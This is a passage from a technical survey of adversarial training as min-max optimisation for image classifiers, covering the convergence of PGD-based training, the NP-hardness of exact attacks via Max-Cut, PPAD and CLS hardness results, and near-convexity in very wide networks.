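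The standard l-infinity ball for MNIST, with ε = 0.3, contains much longer shifts. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a shift with a Euclidean length of 8.4, almost the length of an average image. At the same γ, such a shift would need to raise the loss by 26 to offset the penalty. The penalised adversary is therefore much weaker than the one in standard benchmarks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic when γ is small. In their tests, it matched or beat other methods against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

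They also checked the concavity condition on the trained MNIST network, and it held for 98% of the training images. This is encouraging for that γ, but the theorem requires the condition at every θ reached during training. They suggest verifying it by computing the matrix of second derivatives at each training image, which gives the curvature there but not at the shifted images the attack passes through.

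The network in this check used ELU activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so K is not finite and no γ satisfies the condition. In a small experiment on data with circular symmetry, the ELU network learned a symmetric decision boundary, while the ReLU version trained the same way did not.

A penalty strong enough to guarantee concavity can also move the solution. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) discusses the function g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3 with S = [−2, 2]. Its robust loss has its minimum, 2/3, at θ = 1, where the shifts δ = 1 and δ = −2 give the same loss. The curvature in δ is −2δ, which reaches 4 at δ = −2, so a quadratic penalty γδ²/2 needs γ above 4 to make the inner problem strongly concave. The penalised loss then has its minimum, 0, at θ = 0, where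 the maximiser is δ = 0. Training would therefore end at θ = 0, where the true robust loss is 8/3, four times its minimum.

### A stationarity score for the attack

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, keep the fixed ball S and ask how close an attack has come to solving the inner problem. The length of the input gradient is a poor test, because it can be large at a maximum on the boundary of S. They use a score that takes the boundary into account:

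c(δ) = max over δ′ in S of (δ′ − δ)·∇_δ g(θ, δ).

This is the largest gain that a linear approximation at δ promises anywhere in S. For the l-infinity ball it has a closed form. As in the logistic regression example, the part that depends on δ′ has a maximum of ε times an l1 norm, here that of the gradient, so

c(δ) = ε‖∇_δ g(θ, δ)‖₁ − δ·∇_δ g(θ, δ).

The score is never negative. It is zero if, in every coordinate, either the gradient is zero or δ is at its limit in the direction of ascent.

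If g is concave in δ, it never exceeds its linear approximation, so the attack's loss is within c(δ) of φ. The score then bounds the attack error κ from the previous section, and that section's convergence result applies. Without concavity, a zero score does not show that the loss is close to φ. For example, if g = δ² on S = [−1, 1], the score is zero at δ = 0, where the loss is lowest.

The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes more, namely that g is μ-strongly concave in δ throughout S. In that case a score of at most s places the attack's shift within √(s/μ) of the unique maximiser, and the parameter gradient is off by at most b√(s/μ). With a suitable learning rate and enough steps,

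average of E‖∇φ‖² ≤ 4σ√(HΔ/T) + 2b²s/μ,

where φ is now the average robust loss over the training set, σ² and Δ are defined for it as before, and H = β + b²/μ. The second term is a residual error that only a more accurate attack can reduce.

Wang and colleagues also used the score to design a training schedule. They noticed that PGD reached low scores easily early in training but less easily later. When they replaced PGD with the single-step fast gradient sign method for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust. Their dynamic schedule therefore stops the attack on an example once its score falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and declines linearly, reaching zero at epoch 100 of 120 on CIFAR10. The attack takes at most ten steps, so it may stop before the score reaches the threshold.

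The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 in per cent. PGD-20 is a 20-step PGD attack, and C&W is a 30-step attack by Carlini and Wagner. WideResNet is a large convolutional network.

| Network and training | Clean images | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network, standard robust training | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| 8-layer network, dynamic schedule | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| WideResNet, training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
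| WideResNet, dynamic schedule | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

These gains were respectable in 2019, though the theorem does not explain them. Its bound improves whenever s decreases, so it gives no reason to prefer weak attacks early in training.

### Is the loss concave in the perturbation?

Wang and colleagues justify strong concavity by pointing to the link with distributional robustness. But the concavity in Sinha and colleagues' work came from the term −γ c(δ), and Wang and colleagues' loss has no such term.

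For a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, the strong concavity assumption fails at every radius. As long as the same units stay active, the network's output scores are linear in δ plus a constant. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so g is convex in δ on that region. Every ball, however small, overlaps such a region in a set of positive volume, and g cannot be strongly concave there because it is convex.

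A smooth network could satisfy the assumption, which can be tested with attacks. If g is μ-strongly concave in δ, two attacks that both reach a score of at most s must end within 2√(s/μ) of each other. The perturbations Cevher showed from different starting points were far apart but had similar losses. Either those attacks had not converged, or μ was tiny, or the loss was not strongly concave. The last explanation fits the ReLU argument, but the talk included no scores that would rule out the other two.

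Wang and colleagues also suggest that the inner problem becomes more concave as ε shrinks, but shrinking the ball does not change the second derivatives of g at the points that remain in it. The problem becomes easier because the linear part of g increasingly dominates.

### When the perturbation set is very small

Ostrovskii and colleagues work out how small S must be for a low-order approximation to suffice. To first order, the loss at a shift is g(θ, 0) + δ·∇_δ g(θ, 0), and its maximum over the l-infinity ball is

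g(θ, 0) + ε‖∇_δ g(θ, 0)‖₁.

The inner problem is now linear, and the fast gradient sign method finds its maximiser in one step. The l1 norm still has kinks, so for strongly coupled problems, those with b² above βK, Ostrovskii and colleagues add a quadratic penalty in δ, as in the Huber example. For weakly coupled problems, their algorithm maximises the linear approximation and takes the outer step at the resulting shift. On an l-infinity ball, this is the same as full-batch training with the fast gradient sign method. The number of steps grows like 1/τ² in both versions.

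The threshold depends on D, the Euclidean diameter of S. The linear approximation is wrong by at most KD²/2 at any shift, so the approximate and true robust losses differ by no more than that. From this it follows that the gradients of their Moreau envelopes, with λ = 1/(2β), differ by at most 2D√(βK). (A third-derivative term slightly enlarges β, but it matters little when D is small.) A point whose envelope gradient is at most τ/6 in the approximate problem then has one of at most τ in the original problem if

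D ≤ 5τ / (12√(βK)).

A different argument gives a threshold that depends on b. The parameter gradient varies by at most bD over S, so if bD is much smaller than τ, the adversary's choice of shift hardly matters. Ostrovskii and colleagues show that 24bD ≤ τ is enough for ordinary training at a single fixed shift, such as δ = 0, to find a τ-stationary point of φ. The first-order approximation also allows a diameter proportional to τ, so it improves on ignoring the adversary by at most a constant factor.

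The usual radii are far larger. On CIFAR10, with 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, the ball has a Euclidean diameter of about 3.5. For τ = 0.1, the first condition then requires √(βK) < 0.012, and the condition for ordinary training requires b < 0.0012. The second derivatives of the loss would have to be almost zero. Ostrovskii and colleagues also construct problems in which the approximation fails just beyond the threshold, up to constant factors, so better proofs cannot relax the threshold much for smooth losses in general. A particular network could still behave better than these worst cases.

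A second-order approximation permits a diameter proportional to τ^(2/3), which is larger than τ when τ is small. But the method requires S to be a Euclidean ball and uses higher derivatives, and its number of steps grows like τ^(−13/3). Even maximising the approximation is NP-hard in general when its order is three or higher.

### Soft maxima and sampled attacks

The remaining approach averages over many shifts instead of choosing one. For M fixed candidates with losses g₁, …, g_M, the soft maximum with sharpness k is

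(1/k) log(exp(kg₁) + … + exp(kg_M)).

The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most M times that term. The soft maximum therefore lies between the true maximum and the true maximum plus (log M)/k. The softplus function from the previous section is the soft maximum for two candidates with losses 0 and z.

The gradient of the soft maximum is a weighted average of the candidates' parameter gradients, with weights proportional to exp(kgᵢ). If no parameter gradient is longer than L, differentiating again shows that the curvature is at most β + kL². For |θ|, with candidates 1 and −1, the error is at most 0.69/k and the curvature is at most k. The product of these two bounds is 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the Huber function.

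At an exact tie the weights are equal, so the soft maximum uses the plain average of the tied gradients. An earlier section showed that a small step against this average can raise φ. The same step can still lower the soft maximum, because its excess over φ is greatest at the tie and shrinks as the tied losses separate.

A fixed set of candidates cannot cover a ball with as many dimensions as an image. On CIFAR10, a grid with ten values per coordinate has 10^3072 points, so log M is about 7,100. An error of 0.01 would then require a sharpness of about 710,000. If attacks supply the candidates, M can be small, but the soft maximum approximates the largest loss the attacks found, which may be well below φ.

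Sampling avoids listing the candidates. If one draws δ from S with density proportional to exp(kg(θ, δ)), the expected parameter gradient at δ equals the gradient of the continuous version of the soft maximum. An outer step at a single sampled shift is then an unbiased stochastic gradient step. Drawing such samples is difficult in thousands of dimensions.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, rewrite the maximum over shifts as a maximum over probability densities on S. They conclude that solving the robust problem does not require finding a worst-case shift. However, a density spreads its mass over a set of positive volume, so the average loss under it can come arbitrarily close to the maximum but can reach it only if the maximisers fill a positive volume. Sampling from a sufficiently concentrated density is about as hard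 as finding a maximiser.

Their algorithm, DALE, aims at a much flatter density, proportional to the loss itself. If the loss is 1 + δ on [−1, 1], for example, its maximum is 2 and its uniform average is 1, and under this density its average is only 4/3. Write ℓ for the loss as a function of δ. The expected outer step then uses

∫ ℓ ∇_θ ℓ dδ / ∫ ℓ dδ,

which has the direction of the gradient of ∫ ℓ² dδ. On a single example, an ideal sampler would therefore lower the mean squared loss over S, which depends on every shift and not just on the worst ones. That objective is smooth if the loss is, but Robey and colleagues note that for deep networks the problem remains non-convex in θ.

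In practice, DALE takes a limited number of gradient ascent steps on log ℓ and adds random noise to each. Because the logarithm is increasing, removing the noise and keeping only the signs of the gradient reduces DALE to PGD. The noise level therefore determines how far the method departs from ordinary robust training.

DALE also limits the loss on clean images and adjusts the weight of this constraint during training. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, one setting reached 85.0% on clean images and 50.1% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% for PGD training. With the weight fixed at 0.1, the figures were 86.4% and 49.5%. The PGD baseline had no clean-loss term, so these comparisons do not separate the effects of sampling and the constraint. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes this work, followed by a chapter on robustness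 to most perturbations instead of all of them. That formulation explicitly drops the worst-case requirement as a compromise between average and worst-case performance.

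## Attacks that miss the maximum, and how hard the min-max problem is

Danskin's theorem and the convergence proofs built on it require a true maximiser, or a shift whose loss is provably close to the maximum. A PGD attack guarantees neither, because it raises the loss only until the gradient vanishes, the boundary of S blocks further progress or it runs out of steps, so at best it finds a local maximum.

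### Where attacks stop

Longer attacks on the same network find errors that shorter ones miss. The wide CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the 7-step attack used in training, but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack. For at least 4.2% of the images, the training attack failed although a successful perturbation existed. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under an attack with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% under one with 100 steps and 20 starts.

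Even attacks designed for evaluation often stop too early. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness, past their default iteration limits on 88 CIFAR10 images and 85 ImageNet images. In most cases, the best result came after the default limit. The researchers say their own limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations may still have been too low.

Extra steps do not help an attack that has reached a local maximum. To see how much such attacks miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. As in the measurements Cevher showed, the maxima were far apart but their losses were tightly clustered. There were no outliers, and the loss dipped on the line between any two maxima.

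A small network shows why clustered losses are weak evidence that an attack is near the true maximum. Take four inputs arranged in a ring, S = [−1, 1]⁴, and the output

f(δ) = |δ₁ − δ₂| + |δ₂ − δ₃| + |δ₃ − δ₄| + |δ₄ − δ₁|,

which eight ReLU units can compute. If the correct label is −1, the logistic loss increases with f. The maximum of f is 8, at (1, −1, 1, −1). The derivative with respect to one input is 2 if that input exceeds both its neighbours, −2 if it is below both, and 0 if it lies between them. A sign-based attack therefore raises the peaks, lowers the troughs and leaves everything else where it started.

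With probability 1/3, a random start has two opposite inputs above the other two, and the attack reaches 8. Otherwise the start has one peak and one trough, and the attack stops at 4.

Restarts soon solve this problem, but they fail when one network with 400 inputs contains 100 copies of it. Each run succeeds on about a third of the copies, so the final outputs cluster around 533 with a standard deviation of 19. The best of 100,000 runs would be a little above 600, compared with a true maximum of 800.

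Nobody has shown that trained networks behave like this. Mądry and colleagues concede that their experiments cannot exclude isolated maxima with much larger losses. They argue that first-order methods, which use only gradients, would also struggle to find such maxima, and they compare limiting attackers to these methods with cryptographers' assumption that attackers have limited computing time. This is a reasonable security model, but its guarantee covers only the shifts in S that gradient methods can find.

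### Exact maximisation is NP-hard

The ring is a special case of a problem on graphs. Any graph with n nodes defines a network that has one input δᵢ per node and outputs the sum of |δᵢ − δⱼ| over all edges. This takes one hidden layer with two ReLU units per edge.

1. The output is convex in δ, so its maximum over the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ occurs at a corner.
2. A corner divides the nodes into two groups, those with δᵢ = 1 and those with δᵢ = −1.
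3. An edge between the groups contributes 2 to the output, and an edge within a group contributes 0.

The maximum is therefore twice the largest number of edges that any division into two groups can cut. Finding this number is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Exact maximisation over ReLU networks is at least as hard, even with a single hidden layer.

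The result concerns what happens as networks grow, and it allows any weights. Liang and colleagues note that, for some small networks, mixed-integer programming can exactly solve the closely related problem of finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Attacks can also fail when the problem is easy. For the 100 rings, alternating +1 and −1 around each one gives the maximum immediately, but PGD has almost no chance of finding it.

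### What a missed maximum does to the outer step

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues give an example in which the outer step is zero. The inner loss is max(θδ, 0)², with δ between −1 and 1, which corresponds to a single ReLU unit with squared error. The robust loss is φ(θ) = θ². At θ = 1 the maximiser is δ = 1, but the input gradient is zero at δ = 0. If the attack returns δ = 0, the parameter gradient is also zero and θ does not change, although φ is 1 and could fall to 0.

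An attack that always starts from the clean input, δ = 0, stays there. With random starts, half produce no update because the loss is flat for all negative δ, but the other half reach δ = 1 and give the correct gradient.

An attack that misses the maximum can also reverse the direction of the outer step. The previous section used g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3 with S = [−2, 2], whose robust loss φ has its minimum, 2/3, at θ = 1. At θ = 0.25 the true maximiser is δ = −2, with a loss of 2.17. An attack that starts at δ = 0 climbs to the local maximum at δ = √θ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.08. The gradient of g with respect to θ is δ, so the outer step uses 0.5 instead of −2 and lowers θ when it should raise it. With learning rate 0.1, θ falls to 0.2 and φ rises to 2.27. Further steps take θ to 0, where training with the strong penalty would also end.

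Random starts correct only part of this error. From a uniformly random start, the attack reaches δ = −2 if it begins below −√θ and δ = √θ otherwise. The expected parameter gradient is zero at θ ≈ 0.69, so training with small steps settles near that value. The robust loss there is about 1.29, almost twice the minimum.

### Restricting the perturbation set

To address attacks that stop at a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues choose a subset S′ of S on which that point is the global maximum, and apply Danskin's theorem to S′. They conclude that the outer step makes progress against an adversary confined to S′, and so lowers the loss at the perturbation found.

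In the cubic example, S′ = [0, 2] works at θ = 0.25. The maximum over S′ is (2/3)θ^(3/2), and the step from 0.25 to 0.2 lowers it from 0.083 to 0.060. The reply is correct about S′, but φ rises during the same step. The maximum over S′ is a lower bound on φ, so lowering it does not constrain φ. By construction, S′ leaves out every shift with a higher loss than the one the attack found, including the shifts that determine φ.

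Ordinary calculus, without Danskin's theorem, shows that −∇_θ g is a descent direction for the loss at the perturbation found, if that perturbation is held fixed and the gradient is not zero. A larger S′ gives a stronger conclusion, but it also requires the theorem's condition that tied maximisers do not give conflicting gradients. S′ can also change at every iteration, so successive steps may lower different functions without any one function falling throughout.

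Training a network to resist the perturbations an attack finds may do little to protect it from others, depending on the attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR10 network with the fast gradient sign method, it classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack and none under 7-step PGD. Training with PGD produced a much smaller gap, with accuracy 4.2 points lower under 20-step PGD than under 7-step PGD.

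### What counts as a solution?

If neither minimisation over θ nor maximisation over δ is tractable, one can look for a pair (θ, δ) that meets a weaker condition. There are several alternative definitions of this condition, and in each, the parameters θ range over a set Θ.

A *first-order stationary pair* with accuracy τ satisfies

−∇_θ g(θ, δ)·(θ′ − θ) ≤ τ for every θ′ in Θ, and

∇_δ g(θ, δ)·(δ′ − δ) ≤ τ for every δ′ in S.

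To first order, changing the weights alone can lower the loss by at most τ, and changing the perturbation δ alone can raise it by at most τ. The condition on δ is that the stationarity score of Wang and colleagues is at most τ.

A *Nash equilibrium* requires that neither side can gain anything by moving alone, however far:

g(θ, δ′) ≤ g(θ, δ) ≤ g(θ′, δ) for every θ′ and δ′.

This definition comes from games in which both players choose at the same time. Jin and colleagues point out that robust training is a sequential game, because the adversary attacks a network that is already fixed. The solution to a sequential game is a *global minimax point*, where θ minimises φ and δ is a maximiser at θ. Such a point always exists if g is continuous and θ and δ range over compact sets. The order of play generally matters, except when g is convex in θ and concave in δ.

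Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example g = (θ − δ)², with both variables in [0, 1]. It has no Nash equilibrium, because the parameter would always move to match δ and the adversary would always move δ away. But φ(θ), the larger of θ² and (1 − θ)², has a minimum of 1/4 at θ = 1/2, where the shifts 0 and 1 give equal values. The example also shows that stationarity is a weak condition, since every pair with θ = δ is stationary, including (0, 0), where φ takes its largest value, 1. Liang and colleagues' example also gets stuck at a stationary pair, θ = 1 and δ = 0.

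Jin and colleagues proposed the *local minimax point*, which respects the order of play. It requires δ to be a local maximum of g(θ, ·) and, for every sufficiently small radius r, θ to be a local minimum of the largest loss over shifts within r of δ. For g(θ, δ) = −θ² + 5θδ − δ², the point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, because the loss falls as θ moves away from 0 with δ fixed at 0. If the adversary can respond, it chooses δ = 2.5θ and the loss becomes 5.25θ², so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

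The definition of a local minimax point still confines the adversary to one neighbourhood, so it can exclude a robust minimum where distant shifts tie for the highest loss. In the (θ − δ)² example, the best parameter, 1/2, does not form a local minimax point with either tied shift. If the adversary must stay near δ = 1, moving θ towards 1 lowers the loss. The same happens in the two-layer network w₁w₂x at its robust minimum, (1, 1). Each tied shift has a non-zero parameter gradient there, so neither forms a stationary pair, a Nash equilibrium or a local minimax point with these weights. Stationarity of φ does cover such minima, because it only requires some weighted average of the tied shifts' gradients to be zero.

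### Gradient steps that spiral outwards

Simultaneous gradient steps on θ and δ can fail even if an equilibrium exists. For g = θδ without constraints, the unique Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). One step of size η gives

θ⁺ = θ − ηδ and δ⁺ = δ + ηθ.

When we add the squares, the cross terms −2ηθδ and +2ηθδ cancel, which leaves

(θ⁺)² + (δ⁺)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + δ²).

The iterates circle the equilibrium and move further away at every step. With η = 0.1, the squared distance doubles about every 70 steps. A smaller step size slows the growth, but no sequence of step sizes brings the iterates closer to (0, 0). The function g is linear in each variable, so the failure does not come from a lack of convexity or concavity. Modified gradient methods do converge on such problems.

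Ordinary robust training does not spiral in this way, because it restarts the attack before each outer step. With S = [−1, 1], φ(θ) = |θ|, as in the earlier example, and an exact attack leaves θ oscillating near zero. Jin and colleagues analysed descent-ascent in the limit where δ moves much faster than θ, which is closer to robust training. They showed that its stable limit points are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases, but this does not prove that the method converges.

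### Exact best responses that never converge

Solving both problems completely at each turn can also produce a cycle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a linear classifier w·x with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². The features are independent given the label, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then move its mean to zero or beyond. The two sides alternate:

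- The adversary shifts every example by −yε sign(w), which is a worst case for the current w.
- The learner finds the w that minimises the penalised loss on the shifted data.

If a non-robust feature has positive weight, the shift makes its mean negative for the positive class, so the next weight is zero or negative. A negative weight has the opposite effect. Balcan and colleagues show that w never converges for a family of distributions with one robust feature and many non-robust ones whose means lie between 0 and ε/2. The proof requires bounded variances, enough non-robust features and a large enough λ.

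The cycle occurs even with a single noiseless feature. Let x = 0.1y, ε = 0.3 and λ = 1. If w is positive, the attack changes the feature to −0.2y, and the best response is w = −0.2. The next attack changes the feature to 0.4y, and the best response is w = 0.4. The weight then alternates between −0.2 and 0.4, with penalised robust losses of 1.10 and 1.16, whereas the minimum loss is 1, at w = 0.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives all non-robust features zero weight. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by −yμᵢ, so that on average the feature carries no information about the label. When a feature's weight is zero, all shifts of that feature give the same loss, but with this shift the learner gains nothing by changing the weight. The sign rule never produces this shift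 unless μᵢ is 0 or ±ε. If w = 0 in the example above, the rule leaves the feature unshifted and the learner returns to w = 0.1.

The cycle comes from minimising fully against out-of-date perturbations. Substituting the worst-case shift into the loss before minimising, as in the earlier logistic regression example, gives a convex problem whose solution is the robust one. Deep-network training takes only one small outer step per attack, so the theorem does not show that such training cycles. In this linear model φ is convex, so taking one small step per attack converges if the step sizes shrink suitably.

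### PPAD and CLS in plain words

Researchers use complexity theory to study whether any algorithm could reliably find a stationary pair. A stationary pair always exists if g is smooth and Θ and S are compact and convex. Projected descent-ascent is then a continuous map from the compact convex set Θ × S to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and its fixed points are the stationary pairs. Because a solution always exists, NP-hardness is a poor fit for this search problem, and researchers use other complexity classes instead.

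PPAD is defined through a search on an enormous directed graph. Each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. We know one node where a line starts, and the task is to find another node where some line starts or ends. Such a node must exist because the known line has to end. But we can only ask for the neighbours of one node at a time, and the line may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve this task in polynomial time.

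CLS covers an easier version, in which every node also has a number that increases along each edge. Gradient descent has this structure because the loss decreases along the path. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding a fixed point of gradient descent is complete for CLS, meaning that it is in CLS and is as hard as any problem there. Descent-ascent has no such number, because updates to one variable lower g while updates to the other raise it.

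### Hardness results from 2020 to 2026

Daskalakis and colleagues were the first to prove that finding an approximate local min-max point is hard. Their variables lie in a polytope, a region with flat sides, inside the cube [0, 1]^d. The objective has bounded values and slopes, and L bounds how fast its gradient changes. The task is to find a pair at which neither side can gain τ by a feasible move of length at most r, where r is below √(2τ/L). This problem is PPAD-complete. Any algorithm that can access only values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of d, L, 1/τ and the bound on the slopes. If moves can be as long as the width of the region, such a pair may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

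The polytope constrains θ and δ jointly, so changing the parameters θ can change which shifts δ are allowed. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) simplified the proof by relying on this coupling rather than on the objective. In robust training, however, the set S of allowed shifts is the same for every θ.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that finding a first-order stationary pair of accuracy τ is PPAD-hard even without coupled constraints. The input to their problem is two circuits, which compute a smooth function on [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d and its gradient. Unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no method can solve all such instances in time polynomial in 1/τ and the size of the input.

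Earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria made one player imitate the other. This fails in a min-max problem because the other player then has an incentive to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built an objective that encodes two PPAD-hard problems, so that every stationary pair gives a solution to at least one of them.

Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that on the same domain, any algorithm that can query only values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in d to find a stationary pair, even if 1/τ grows only polynomially with d. The bound holds even with unlimited computation between queries, and it does not depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD. The table compares this result with the other cases they describe, all for smooth objectives.

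| Objective | Queries for accuracy τ |
|---|---|
| Convex in θ, concave in δ | Polynomial in d and log(1/τ), for a global solution |
| Non-convex in θ, no adversary | About 1/τ² |
| Non-convex in θ, concave in δ | Polynomial in d and 1/τ |
| Non-convex in θ, non-concave in δ | Exponential in d |

Concavity in δ therefore reduces the number of queries needed from exponential to polynomial. The coupled problem of Daskalakis and colleagues is hard even when the objective is concave in δ, which confirms that its hardness came from the constraints.

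In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues study the min-max problem with one parameter and one perturbation coordinate, each between 0 and 1. The input is a program that computes a smooth function and its gradient, and the task is to find a point that one descent-ascent step moves by less than τ. They prove that this problem is CLS-hard, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy is unlikely to exist. They also prove that any deterministic algorithm that can only query the function and its gradient needs at least on the order of 1/√τ queries in the worst case.

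The two-dimensional problem is still easy at moderate accuracy. A fixed point exists and the map has a bounded rate of change, so checking a grid of about 1/τ² points always finds a solution. The amount of computation becomes exponential only as the dimension grows. Kalavasis and colleagues also cite two other 2026 papers that prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives in many variables, so the problem can be hard even without a complicated loss surface.

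### What the theorems mean for trained networks

These theorems rule out a general-purpose algorithm with a guarantee for every smooth objective, but they do not show that training fails on any particular network. The proofs construct objectives that encode long paths or circuits, whereas a network's loss comes from data and a fixed architecture, with weights θ and input shift δ. Nobody has shown that the losses that arise in training contain such structures. The theorems also assume smooth objectives, so they do not directly apply to ReLU networks.

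Robust training also has a different goal, which is a low φ. A stationary pair is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low φ, as the (θ − δ)² example showed, so a method could fail to find any stationary pair and still produce a robust network.

This difference also explains why the hardness results do not contradict the convergence theorem of Davis and Drusvyatskiy for weakly convex losses. That theorem bounds the number of outer steps, assuming that an oracle supplies a maximiser at each step. A single oracle call can replace exponentially many gradient queries. The theorem also guarantees a different output, a point near an almost stationary point of φ, which need not belong to any stationary pair. When g is concave in δ, gradient ascent can replace the oracle, so that case needs only polynomially many queries.

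PGD cannot be guaranteed to replace the oracle for a general network. Jin and colleagues allow the attack an error of up to κ, but in the Max-Cut network, any attack with an output error below 2 would give the size of the largest cut. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack can keep its error that low for all networks. A bound on κ therefore has to come from special properties of the network.

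## Very wide networks, where the loss is almost convex

A convergence proof needs no bound on the attack error κ if the inner loss g is convex or nearly convex in θ around the starting point. The loss of a network with hidden layers is not convex over the whole parameter space, but the counterexamples in the first section involve parameter vectors that are far apart. A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight moves only slightly, and over these short distances its output is almost linear in θ.

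### Why width makes a network nearly linear

Take a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(θ, x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x).

The output weights aᵣ stay fixed at 1 or −1, and θ collects the trainable vectors wᵣ. Assume that all inputs, shifted or not, have length 1, and that the slope of the activation function σ is bounded and changes at a rate of at most C. Now let training move θ by a total distance R. The linear part of the change in output can be of order R, however wide the network is. If Δwᵣ is the change in wᵣ, the linear approximation is wrong by at most

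(1/√m) Σᵣ (C/2)(Δwᵣ·x)² ≤ CR²/(2√m).

Quadrupling the width therefore halves the error but does not shrink the linear part.

If the loss is a convex function of the output, it becomes nearly convex in θ. Suppose its slope with respect to the output is at most 1 in size. Two points θ and u within R of the start are at most 2R apart, so

g(u, δ) ≥ g(θ, δ) + ∇_θ g(θ, δ)·(u − θ) − ξ, with ξ = 2CR²/√m.

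This is the tangent inequality of a convex function, up to an error of ξ. The same ξ works for every δ in S because the bound depends only on the length of the input. For C = 1 and R = 10, an error of 0.1 requires m = 4 million.

The downward curvature of g is at most C/√m, so φ is β-weakly convex, in the terms of the earlier section on weak convexity, with β = C/√m. Widening the network brings β towards zero.

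Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime, after the kernel

K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(θ, x)·∇_θ f(θ, x′),

which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a small gradient step on x′ changes the output at x. While the network is nearly linear in θ, its parameter gradients barely change, so the kernel keeps its initial value.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved a near-convexity result for deep ReLU networks, whose activation has no finite C. A ReLU unit behaves linearly unless it switches on or off as the weights move, and in a wide random network few units are close enough to their threshold to switch. This holds with high probability for one fixed input, but the adversary can choose among infinitely many. Gao and colleagues therefore cover the sphere of inputs with finitely many points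 and treat a shift of the input between these points as a small change to the first trained weight matrix. The probability of failure at each point falls exponentially with a power of m, so a width polynomial in the input dimension d is enough for all the points at once.

### The regret argument

The rest of the proof comes from online learning. In each round, a learner chooses parameters θ_t, an opponent reveals a loss function G_t, and the learner incurs the loss G_t(θ_t) and takes a gradient step. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters. Gradient descent keeps the average regret small for any sequence of convex losses, even if the opponent sees θ_t before choosing G_t.

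Gao and colleagues treat the attack as this opponent. Let δᵢᵗ be the shift that the attack finds for example i at step t, and let

G_t(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(θ, δᵢᵗ),

with the shifts held fixed. Write Φ(θ) for the average robust loss over the n examples, and let u minimise Φ among all parameters within distance R of the start. If an outer step leaves this ball, a projection moves θ to the nearest point inside it. The argument then goes as follows.

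1. Let v_t be the gradient of G_t at θ_t. The projection cannot increase the distance to u, so the identity used for convex losses gives
   ‖θ_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η v_t·(θ_t − u) + η²‖v_t‖².
2. By near-convexity, v_t·(θ_t − u) ≥ G_t(θ_t) − G_t(u) − ξ.
3. Insert this bound and add up T steps. The squared distances cancel except for the first and last. If no gradient is longer than L, the average of G_t(θ_t) − G_t(u) is at most R²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ξ.
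4. The best constant learning rate, η = R/(L√T), makes this bound RL/√T + ξ.
5. Every δᵢᵗ lies in S, and Φ(u) uses the worst shifts for u. Hence G_t(u) ≤ Φ(u), whichever shifts the attack chose.

Together these steps give

average of G_t(θ_t) over the run ≤ Φ(u) + RL/√T + ξ.

The left-hand side is the average surrogate robust loss, meaning the loss at the perturbations the attack found. With R = 10, L = 1 and 10,000 steps, the regret term RL/√T is 0.1, and the learning rate is also 0.1. Halving the regret term takes four times as many steps.

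Only step 2 uses near-convexity. No step requires −v_t to be a descent direction or the attack to find a maximiser, unique or not. The surrogate loss need not be continuous in θ, since the attack may jump from one shift to another as θ changes.

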